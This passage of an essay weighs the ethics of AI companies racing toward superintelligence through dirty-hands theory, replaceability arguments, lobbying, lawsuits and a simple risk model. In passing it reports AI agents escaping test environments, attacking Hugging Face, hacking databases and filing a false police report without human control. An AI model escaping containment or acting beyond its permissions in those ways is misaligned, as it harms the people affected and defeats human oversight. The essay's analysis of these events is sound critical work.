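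Pettit's real example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly two hundred people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran the ferry. The manslaughter case against the company collapsed because prosecutors could not show that any one senior person was guilty.

A company cannot feel remorse, but it can admit the wrong, compensate people and change how it makes decisions, which is most of what remorse leads a person to do. Punishing a company fairly is harder, because a fine falls on shareholders and staff who may have opposed the decision. Holding the company responsible also shouldn't excuse its leaders. When Amodei decides to seek money from governments he distrusts, he is responsible for that choice, whatever the company must also do to make amends.

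### What a company could pay

The obvious way to make amends is with money. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This is generous, but it is an odd way to make amends for a wrong, because the founders keep the gains until they have succeeded and then choose who receives them. Giving up some of the company's lead, as Amodei says Anthropic has done, is better because it takes away what the company gained by the wrong and slows the race slightly.

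An honest admission is a smaller sacrifice. Hubinger made one when he publicly agreed with Coxon, but he spoke for himself. A company that took the dirty-hands view would state in its own name that it is exposing people to a danger that no private company should be allowed to create. Saying this to customers and investors would be awkward, which is partly why it would count as a sacrifice.

Some wrongs can be put right. Anthropic used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, but it has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones. Carlsmith thinks the agreements were bad and that a co-founder's public comment about them was misleading at first. He is easier on Anthropic over the early investors who came away thinking it would not push the frontier forward. If it broke a promise to them, he counts that against the company, but he thinks its reluctance was sincere and that giving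 up a sincere reluctance differs from breaking a promise. That distinction is correct, but people who relied on the reluctance are still owed an explanation.

De Wijze argued in 2018 that when leaders dirty their hands on behalf of a democracy, all its citizens should help compensate the victims, even those who objected, perhaps through higher taxes. Coady, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agrees that dissenters may owe something but denies they share the guilt. He thinks being citizens may give them a special responsibility to criticize the decision and help repair the damage. If this holds for companies too, employees like Carlsmith should perhaps criticize their employer more often than he committed to.

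Nobody can compensate the victims of human extinction, so a company that imposes that risk has to answer for it while the risk still exists. The only way to do that is to let somebody outside the company judge what it is doing and stop it if necessary. Unlike Walzer's politicians, AI companies already face courts and regulators that can judge them, and Anthropic has begun to let in outside evaluators.

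### Coady's way out

Coady thinks that philosophers discuss dirty hands too narrowly, as though the person's circumstances could never change. He draws attention to people who are already involved in something wrong and want to get out of it, which he calls extrication. He wrote about it in 1989 in connection with nuclear deterrence, which he considered immoral. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy his example is a politician who inherits an unjust war. The reasoning goes in four steps:

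1. The politician is responsible for a continuing wrong, because of what his predecessors did or what he once did himself.
2. Stopping immediately might hurt more innocent people, or might be politically impossible.
3. He therefore continues the war for a time, in whatever way best prepares for withdrawal.
4. He changes the conditions that led to the war, for example by reforming colonial policy, removing belligerent officials and reconsidering alliances, so that he or his successors are unlikely to face the same choice again.

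The last step is a duty. Coady writes that if the politician makes no such effort, his appeal to necessity "should ring hollow".

This fits a safety-motivated company better than the ticking bomb does. The company can admit that the race is wrong, argue that leaving it today would make things worse, and carry on while it works for an agreement that lets everyone slow down. But it has to really intend to get out. A general who says he is fighting on only in order to withdraw, but keeps opening new fronts, is not extricating himself. A company also needs some idea of what would count as the exit and when it expects to reach it, because otherwise "for a time" could mean for as long as the company exists.

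### Joining in order to restrain

Carlsmith chose to join Anthropic, and Coady is much more doubtful about people who choose their position than about those who inherit it. He discusses the philosopher Victor Tadros, who argued in 2020 that someone may take part in a war he knows to be unjust to make sure it is fought with more restraint. Coady doubts that one recruit could have an effect proportional to the wrongs he would have to commit or condone. Armies are authoritarian, and the recruit's superiors would constantly press him to kill soldiers he has no right to harm, and very likely civilians too. Coady thinks more kindly of a conscript who limits the harm he does while looking for a chance to desert.

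Carlsmith is in a better position than the recruit. He can resign whenever he likes, he can publicly criticize the effort he is part of, and nobody orders him to kill. He also has more influence than a private soldier if the document he works on shapes how Claude behaves. But Coady's doubt applies well to the thousands of other employees at frontier companies, most of whom cannot change the company's direction and whose work makes its models more capable. In an October 2026 interview, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, advised people who prioritize safety to leave these companies.

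Cécile Fabre's work on spying can also be applied to the safety researchers. She holds that a country planning an unjust war has no right to spy on its victim to help it fight that war. But if spying would show that a planned target is civilian, and so spare it, the country may be justified in spying, or even obliged to, although it should not be planning the war at all. Fabre calls this a second-best justification and says a moral taint remains. Similarly, a company that ought not to be racing would still have a duty to make its models as safe as it can, but doing so wouldn't show that it was right to race.

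### Asking for shared limits

On 28 July 2026, the companies' staff made their clearest attempt to change the circumstances, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the letter as a request for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

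According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer had forced the company to pause training, and he later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

The letter satisfies part of Coady's fourth step, since a slowdown that nobody can verify or enforce is unlikely to last. But the letter did not commit anyone to slow down or specify a point at which they should. Signatories whose job was to make models more capable could continue after signing, and presumably most did.

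Amodei went further in September. Besides bringing evaluators into Anthropic, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that their governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He noted that companies would need government support for some of this, because the law makes it difficult for competitors to agree to slow down together. In November he turned the plan into five principles for a law. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside their companies. The law would also limit how fast companies could let AI systems improve their successors, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

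This is a serious effort to change the conditions of the race, and it would constrain Anthropic along with everyone else. But Amodei wants a smaller change than Carlsmith, who wants nobody to build superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. Amodei thinks stopping is undesirable as well as infeasible, so for him the wrong, if there is one, is going too fast. He would regard a well-regulated race as a success, while Carlsmith might still think a company in that race was imposing a risk that no company should impose.

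The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's method of getting out makes the problem worse. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic pushes its rivals to race on both. Mowshowitz doesn't think that is a good trade, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Coady's politician would also make the problem worse if every extra month of fighting gave the enemy a new reason to continue.

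### What the companies lobbied for

Companies often support regulation in general but oppose specific bills, so their lobbying is better evidence of their position than their essays. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one that narrowed the state's power to enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. After legislators adopted many of them, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom, who later vetoed the bill, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

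Anthropic did better the next year. Amodei publicly fought an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and his company endorsed SB 53, a milder California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. OpenAI asked Newsom to count compliance with European or federal arrangements as compliance with California's rules. Anthropic was less supportive of New York's RAISE Act at first. Clark worried in June 2025 that it was too broad and might hurt small companies, but both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support when the governor signed it that December.

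By 2026 the two companies' money was on opposite sides of the fight over AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a political group that wants a national framework to override state AI laws, according to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI itself, though, has asked for mandatory federal rules and for California to toughen a law the company once fought. Anthropic gave $40 million to a rival group, Public First Action. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reported that groups affiliated with Anthropic put $10 million into a campaign to elect Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, and that he lost to a candidate who benefited from the other side's attacks. Anthropic also disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent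 evaluators every four months, according to *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* (The Information).

Critics say Anthropic lobbies to burden its competitors. That may be partly true, but a rule that suits a company can still be a good one, particularly if the company can't slow down alone. What Anthropic asks for when a rule would give someone power over it is more revealing.

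In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposals. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The draft would require the court to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not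 the harm of letting the model go ahead.

The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, and stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, but found good provisions in it on security and on AI systems that escape control.

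Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said that the draft's language on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He added that the company had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices and that it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) rightly replied that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for. As with SB 1047, Anthropic wanted tight limits on the government's power to act before a disaster, the only time when acting could prevent an extinction.

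In November, Amodei took a different line, writing that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from being sued. Mowshowitz quotes these passages with approval. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that on 7 December Amodei acknowledged mistakes over the draft, saying that his team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the text. He deserves some credit for the admission. But his failure to read the rules Anthropic was proposing matters because, on Coady's account, changing the rules of the race is what entitles the company to stay in it for now.

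## The view that a company has no authority to make this choice

Some critics deny that Anthropic has the right to decide whether to build advanced AI, although most people who debate the question assume it does. These critics think a company has no more right to decide how much danger the public should face than an airline has to take its country to war. They also dislike saying that executives have dirty hands, because it implies that executives are statesmen.

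On this view, Anthropic could be right in all its forecasts and still have no authority to act on them. A bus passenger who drives better than the driver may not push him aside, even if that would make everyone on board a little safer. Carlsmith accepted part of this view when he wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, but he thought he could still do good by working at one.

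### Whether only politicians get dirty hands

The simplest version of the view, that only people in government face the problem of dirty hands, is hard to defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Stocker argues that the same kind of conflict occurs throughout moral life. Coady adds that a mother trying to keep her children alive in a refugee camp may plausibly feel the same necessity that Walzer allows governments to plead. Business ethicists use the idea too. In 2009 George Brenkert urged his colleagues to take "moral compromise" seriously, citing Google's decision to open a search engine in China and obey the government's censorship rules.

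An executive can do wrong for a good reason, but he may be unable to claim the permission to do so that people sometimes give politicians, if that permission comes with an office he doesn't hold. Philosophers use the term "role morality" for the idea that some jobs bring special duties. A lawyer, for example, has a duty to defend a client who may be guilty, and a political leader's job might include doing terrible things to protect the community.

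Coady doubts that this works even for politicians, because a role has moral force only if general morality supports it. A Mafia hit man's job requires him to murder informers, but that gives him no moral reason to do it. Even the duties of a respectable role have to give way when lives are at stake. Coady's example is a counsellor at the University of California, Berkeley, whose client planned to kill his former girlfriend, Tarasoff. The counsellor broke confidentiality to tell the police, who investigated but did nothing more. The client killed her, and a court later held that the counsellor should also have warned her or her family.

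General morality supports an executive's role because lawful trade usually leaves people better off. That justifies a duty to the company's owners and, at a public benefit corporation, to its stated purpose, but not a power to decide what risk of death strangers should bear. If the Tarasoff case is any guide, an executive who learns that the company's product may kill people owes them a warning, whatever it costs the owners. Amodei has often given such warnings, but they don't entitle him to keep making the product.

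### Walzer's three marks of politics

The three things that make people distrust politicians, on Walzer's account, fit AI companies unevenly.

A politician claims to act "on our behalf, even in our name", while also acting for himself, since success brings him power and glory. This description fits AI companies well. OpenAI's Charter said its main duty was to humanity, and its leaders stand to gain enormously if it succeeds. But humanity can't vote out OpenAI's board the way voters can remove a politician who claims to act for them.

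Politicians also rule over people. They tax, license, forbid and permit, and they take risks that endanger others. "Politics, after all, is his adventure," Walzer writes. "It is not always ours." An AI company can't tax anyone, and people who dislike its chatbot can use another one or none, but not being a customer doesn't protect them from the danger. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a group of nonprofits lists things that AI agents did that year without human control: they tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

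The likeness is weakest in the use of violence. AI companies have no police or prisons, and a government can overrule them. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its Mythos 5 model soon after launching it. *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, called this a federal suspension. The armed forces use the companies' models, but officers give the orders. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, but nobody at OpenAI told them to. This could change, because a company that built superintelligence might command more force than most states.

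Walzer argues that politicians may dirty their hands because of the duty of their office. AI companies are suspect for many of the same reasons as politicians, but they don't hold that office, so his argument wouldn't justify their compromises even if their dilemma matched a politician's exactly.

### Who could have authorized an AI company

Several philosophers think a politician's licence comes from the voters. Dennis Thompson wrote in 1987 that a politician with dirty hands acts "not only for us, but with our consent". Martin Hollis held that political authority ultimately comes from the people, so when politicians' hands get dirty, "so do ours".

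In 2013, David Archard tried to explain how this works. A community divides its work and leaves governing to some of its members for efficiency. Archard thinks it also divides moral permissions and duties, so that people in different roles may do different things. Citizens authorize their leaders to act within this arrangement, and therefore share the guilt when the leaders do something terrible that the role requires.

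Coady answers with the example of a debt collector. Someone who hires a debt collector authorizes him to recover the money, but not to torture the debtor, even if torture is the only way to get a large debt paid. Giving someone a job doesn't give him permission to use every means that might accomplish it. Coady adds that leaders with dirty hands have often broken the law or gone against the declared policies that got them elected. He also thinks that citizens who opposed the deed don't share the guilt for it.

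Both views count against the AI companies. On Archard's view, leaders share their guilt with the people who authorized them, so a company that nobody authorized bears its guilt alone. On Coady's, even a vote in Congress to let Anthropic build advanced AI would not permit every way of building it.

It is hard to find anyone who has authorized these companies to risk other people's lives. Investors and customers can accept risks only for themselves. Delaware's attorney general may come closest, since she acted on humanity's behalf when she let OpenAI restructure. But her review covered a charity's assets and control, and most of humanity has no vote in Delaware. California's legislature passed SB 53, and legislators who regulate an activity usually mean to allow it. Frontier development is therefore lawful, but the legislature did not ask any company to do it on the public's behalf.

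### What the public says

Polls give some idea of whether the public would authorize a company to make this choice, though they can't grant that authority themselves. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 about the speed of AI development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said that about competing with China, which is one of the main reasons companies and politicians give for hurrying.

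Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys on AI because the wording of a question can change the answers considerably. More people were negative than positive in all five. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52% of Americans were "more concerned than excited" about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option.

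People outside the United States feel more positive about AI. Gallup found that adults with positive feelings about it outnumbered those with negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries, as Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. Their views matter because people everywhere face the danger.

None of these questions is about whether a private company may take a one-in-ten chance with everyone's life. Someone can like using AI and still be horrified by that risk, or think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to stop. Still, the American results make it hard to claim that the public in the companies' home country asked for this race.

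### A lawsuit over who decides

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, made a version of this argument in a San Francisco lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public's health or enjoyment. They write that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

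Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs make their case largely from the companies' own words. They quote Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime, and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite a document that Anthropic filed two days before the lawsuit, as part of its plan to sell shares to the public, in which it warned that an AI catastrophe might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Investors get such warnings so that they can decide not to buy, but the rest of the public faces the same catastrophe without that choice.

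The nonprofits may well lose. They are asking one state's courts to stop five companies from working on a technology that affects the whole world, and a judge could easily conclude that legislators should make that decision. Even if the nonprofits won, every other developer would be free to continue.

Public officials can claim more authority than a nonprofit, but most have asked for weaker measures. Florida sued OpenAI in June and later asked the court to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight other states asked for an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had negotiated OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, accuses the company in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* of using a flawed environment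 to test models it knew were dangerous. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

### Judging one's own necessity

An AI company decides for itself whether the danger from its rivals justifies staying in the race, and it makes a lot of money if the answer is yes. A judge with a similar conflict of interest, such as shares in one of the parties, steps down from the case even if he would have ruled correctly.

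Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, made this complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), five days after Amodei's September essay. He grants that Amodei means what he writes. But Anthropic was winning the race, advertising a potential market of $30 trillion and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI postponed its own share sale that month, so a delay was at least possible.

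Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic will revise them whenever they get in its way. He is especially harsh about the outside evaluators Amodei invited into the company. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that banks have those supervisors only because the government requires it. He argues that an evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic and earns a fifth of what the staff earn will eventually apply for a job there. He likens the scheme to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. This is a good objection to a voluntary scheme. It has less force against the law Amodei proposed in November, which would make evaluators compulsory, though somebody would still have to pay them properly.

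Other critics fault Anthropic's governance because the company never explained what evidence would convince it that AI is very hard to make safe, or how it would reach that conclusion. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as though AI might prove that hard to make safe until it had enough evidence to the contrary. If AI did prove that hard, the company would sound the alarm and might push for a halt. In December 2024 Hubinger took one of Anthropic's own experiments as a sign that alignment would not be easy. The following July, Amodei, who runs the company, said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would have no way to control the technology. Both statements could be true, but Amodei's is more optimistic.

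### Pleading an emergency one helped to create

The politician in Walzer's torture case has "no responsibility for the war" that he inherits. AI companies can't say that about the race.

Public Citizen made the point angrily when dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published an open letter about the threats from AI. JB Branch, who directs the group's work on federal AI policy, said companies should not fight regulation and then "cry for help when the dangers they helped create come knocking". The group also called the letter hypocritical, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*.

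A man who carelessly starts a forest fire should still cut down his neighbour's orchard if that is the only way to save the village. But he owes his neighbour far more than a stranger who did the same would, and the villagers have good reason to let somebody else choose which trees to cut. Similarly, a company that caused an emergency owes more than one that didn't and has a weaker claim to be in charge, but its role in causing the emergency doesn't settle what it should do now.

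The charge fits some companies better than others. DeepMind and OpenAI began when there was much less of a race to join. Anthropic's founders can say that the race was already under way in 2021 and that they inherited it, like Walzer's politician. But several of them had helped to build OpenAI's early models, and they have competed hard ever since. How much any of these companies sped up the race is an empirical question, but the moral charge requires only that they contributed knowingly, and Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field.

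### What the companies can reply

The charge that Anthropic profits from its own argument is the easiest to answer, because an argument can be sound even if the person making it profits from it. If mixed motives disqualified people from governing, nobody could govern. But Anthropic's case for staying in the race depends on forecasts and on tests of its own models that outsiders can't easily check. They have to take some of it on trust, and it is reasonable to trust a company less when it stands to profit.

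The companies can also say that they have asked for regulation. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded to Florida's request by saying that governments should set robust safety standards for the entire industry, "not just one company". He added that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. The pause is more impressive than the call for regulation, because a company that asks for rules but keeps building while it waits has not left the decision to governments, especially if it is also lobbying them over the rules.

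Anthropic defied an elected government when it refused to lift its limits for the Pentagon, but that need not count against it here, because people need much less authority to refuse to do something than to impose a danger on others. A company can have every right to turn down a customer even if it has no right to endanger the public.

The companies' best reply is that nobody with proper authority was acting. By November 2026 Congress had not regulated AI, and President Trump had so far encouraged the companies to police themselves, according to Swenson. Many Americans also don't trust politicians to handle it. In the September poll, 39% said that neither party could do a good job on AI, Labow reports, although that doesn't mean they would rather have Anthropic decide. The companies can also argue that no single government has authority over everyone at risk. Congress answers to about one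 in twenty-five people worldwide. But it does at least answer to some of the people at risk, and it can negotiate with governments that answer to others.

If a bus driver collapses, a passenger may take the wheel. He should pull over and hand control to someone qualified as soon as they arrive. An AI company that claims this kind of emergency authority would have to defer to regulators once they appeared, even when their rules hurt its business. It would also have to show that AI development was heading for disaster without it, and that its own participation has not just sped that development up.

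## Would the harm happen anyway, and does staying ahead reduce it?

Whether the harm would happen anyway and whether staying ahead reduces it are factual questions, and people who are equally afraid of AI disagree about them. Karnofsky expects that AI would arrive only slightly later if everyone who shares his worries stayed out of AI companies. Coxon thinks the belief that a race is unavoidable helps to cause one. Karnofsky relies on replaceability, the claim that if one actor refuses to do a harmful thing, another will do it with much the same result. Philosophers were arguing about that claim long before anyone applied it to AI.

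### The scientist who says someone else will do it

The main example in the British philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; Polish translation 2003) is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. People defended British arms sales to apartheid South Africa in the same way. Glover points out that if this excuse works, it works for almost anything, since somebody will always take a job as a hired killer or a police torturer.

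He still thinks the excuse is hard to refute, particularly for people who, like him, judge acts by their results. He holds that an act which truly makes no difference isn't wrong, as Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains. But he thinks people claim far too easily that their acts make no difference.

One mistake is to treat a small difference as no difference. Glover contrasts voting with using electricity. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, the other loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, so nearly every vote leaves the result unchanged. But someone who runs a heater during a power shortage may lengthen everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second. Nobody will notice, but each heater makes the blackout longer.

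In Glover's most memorable example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead, because no villager could notice the loss of a single bean. The bandits eat as much as before, the villagers go just as hungry, and every bandit can claim that he harmed nobody. Glover concludes that each person is responsible for his share of a harm that many people cause together, even if no one could detect his share.

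AI companies may face both kinds of case. Lost time is like the blackout. If extra time to prepare is as valuable as Amodei says, and ten companies together use up a year of it, each has used up about five weeks, and the other nine companies' actions don't excuse that. But a catastrophe might be more like the election. If a rival would build the same uncontrollable system a month later, one company's refusal to build it may not save anyone. So even if a company couldn't have prevented the disaster, it can still have done harm by making it happen sooner.

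### The example one sets

Glover's more promising reply to the scientist is that taking the job has other effects. If he turns it down, he can look for useful research that the person who takes the job instead might never have done. If he accepts, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. Refusing on principle may have a small good effect on what other scientists find acceptable, and it lets him campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite.

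The job may also change him. If he tried to slow the research by working as little as he could without getting fired, he would have to deceive people every day, and few people can confine that much deceit to one part of their lives.

These effects may not be enough to make the job wrong for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, because hardly anyone sees the example he sets. Glover contrasts him with someone as famous as Bertrand Russell, whose choice could have mattered a great deal. Frontier AI companies are much more like Russell, since politicians, investors and thousands of researchers watch what they do.

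When Anthropic was first raising money, the computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest, partly because he didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives much of his money to AI safety, had the same worry but invested anyway. He thinks the founders could easily have raised the money from ordinary venture capitalists.

An example can also set off what Glover calls a spiral, in which each person's choice makes the next person more likely to choose the same. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. An AI race could speed up this way, and some critics hope it could also slow down this way. They argue that if Anthropic closed a business worth billions because it feared causing extinction, employees at its rivals would take the danger much more seriously. That's possible, but people usually can't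 tell where a spiral will start or how fast it will go. Karnofsky predicts instead that rivals would celebrate and find it easier to recruit, which is at least as plausible.

Glover doesn't think it helps to answer the scientist with the common question "What if everyone did the same?" The philosopher David Lyons had argued that a fair version of the question must describe the scientist's whole situation, including the equally qualified person who is ready to take his place. That version tends to have the same answer as asking what happens if he alone takes the job. Leaving out what others will do can be disastrous. A country that disarms because the world would be better if every country did may be destroyed if no other country follows.

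People in AI circles have raised the same question again using functional decision theory, which says that a person should choose as if choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Tallinn accepts that people can fairly criticize his investment on this basis. Dai refused to invest, but he doubts that the theory applies, because people's reasons vary so much that one person's choice determines very little about anyone else's.

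### Whether a replaceable person is responsible

Many people feel that even if all these effects came to nothing, the scientist should still refuse. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not with his help. Glover admires people who live like this, but he thinks we can admire a person's character without agreeing with their decision. He suspects the principle lets people keep their hands clean while others suffer the consequences.

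He makes the point by retelling a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire, and an angel starts to pull her out with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. Other sinners grab hold of her, hoping to get out too. She kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill defends replaceable workers in a different way, by asking whether they leave their victims worse off. He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could become an engineer at a petrochemical company and give much of her salary to charity. The company's carbon emissions harm everyone slightly. But if another engineer would take the job and cause the same emissions, Sophie makes nobody worse off. If she causes fewer emissions than the other engineer would, everyone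 is better off, including the people she is supposedly harming. MacAskill doesn't extend this defence to hit men or concentration camp guards.

His argument applies quite well to AI companies, because extinction would kill everyone whichever company caused it. If a careful company lowers the total risk, it improves the chances of survival of every person it endangers. But the argument holds only if the total risk falls, and somebody who wants a job has a reason to overestimate how easily others could replace him.

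80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, sometimes used replaceability in its early days "as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs". In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it withdrew the simple version of the argument and apologized for it. If another person would have done half of the harm anyway, the other half can still be a lot. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary. The person it hires is also usually the best candidate, who in a harmful job may do more harm than the runner-up would have. The runner-up then works somewhere else, which has its own effects. All of this applies to a company that builds unusually good AI models.

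*If not me, then who?* develops a psychological model in which people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. By that standard, a company that tells investors nobody else could do its work can't easily defend itself to critics by saying it is replaceable.

The philosopher Philip Swenson thinks a person is responsible for an outcome only if he made a difference to it. Luck can therefore affect which outcomes he is responsible for, but Swenson thinks it can't affect how responsible he is. From a company's point of view, it is largely luck whether a rival is ready to cause the same disaster. So on this account, a company with such a rival might not be responsible for the disaster itself, but it would be no less to blame.

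### A simple model

Someone who cares only about total risk can write the question as a formula. Suppose some company will eventually build a decisive AI system, one so powerful that its builder's care largely determines whether a catastrophe follows. Suppose also that a careful company is deciding whether to stay at the frontier.

- *q* is the chance that the careful company builds the decisive system, if it stays.
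- *r*₁ is the risk of catastrophe if a rival builds it.
- *r*₂ is the risk if the careful company builds it.
- *i* is the fall in risk from the careful company's influence on others.
- *a* is the risk that it adds by speeding up the field.

If the company leaves, a rival builds the system and the risk is *r*₁. If it stays, the risk is *q* × *r*₂ + (1 − *q*) × *r*₁ − *i* + *a*. Staying therefore lowers the risk only if

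*q*(*r*₁ − *r*₂) + *i* > *a*

The table illustrates this with invented numbers, using two guesses about how much risk the careful company adds by speeding up the field. In both cases, the careful company has a 30% chance of building the decisive system. The risk is 30% if a rival builds it and 15% if the careful company does, and the careful company's influence lowers the risk by two percentage points.

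| Illustrative numbers | Speed adds 5 points | Speed adds 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the company leaves | 30% | 30% |
| Change because it may build the system itself | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Change from its influence on others | −2 | −2 |
| Change from speeding up the field | +5 | +8 |
| Risk if the company stays | 28.5% | 31.5% |

Staying in the race cuts the risk by 1.5 points in one case and raises it by 1.5 points in the other, and nobody can measure the effect of speed accurately enough to tell which case we are in. The result depends just as much on the other guesses. If speed adds five points but the careful company's system would carry a risk of 25% instead of 15%, staying raises the total risk by 1.5 points. If the company has no influence on its rivals, staying raises it by half a point.

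These numbers affect one another, though the formula treats them as independent. A company improves its chance of building the decisive system mainly by moving faster, which speeds up the field. Competing hard may also make the company less careful. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly to keep up, which protected *q* but may have raised *r*₂.

The formula also treats all rivals as the same. If Anthropic closed and its staff and customers mostly went to another fairly careful company, the world would lose much less than if they went to the most reckless one. The formula leaves out AI's benefits, broken promises, the lack of consent, and any good a public departure might do as a warning. Starting a company is also a different decision from staying in business. Anthropic can't undo any acceleration it has already caused, so only what it would add from now on counts against staying.

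### How much safer the careful company is

Several companies are close together at the frontier, so none can count on building the decisive system. It is harder to say how much safer the world would be if Anthropic built it. The company's safety research may well make its systems less dangerous than a rival's. But in the summer of 2026 its models broke out of test environments, as OpenAI's did, and Hubinger admits that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If nobody knows how to control such a system, being careful may not help much.

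Outsiders also depend on the companies for most of their information about this. According to GovAI, one reason Anthropic gave for rewriting its RSP was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

### What rivals copied

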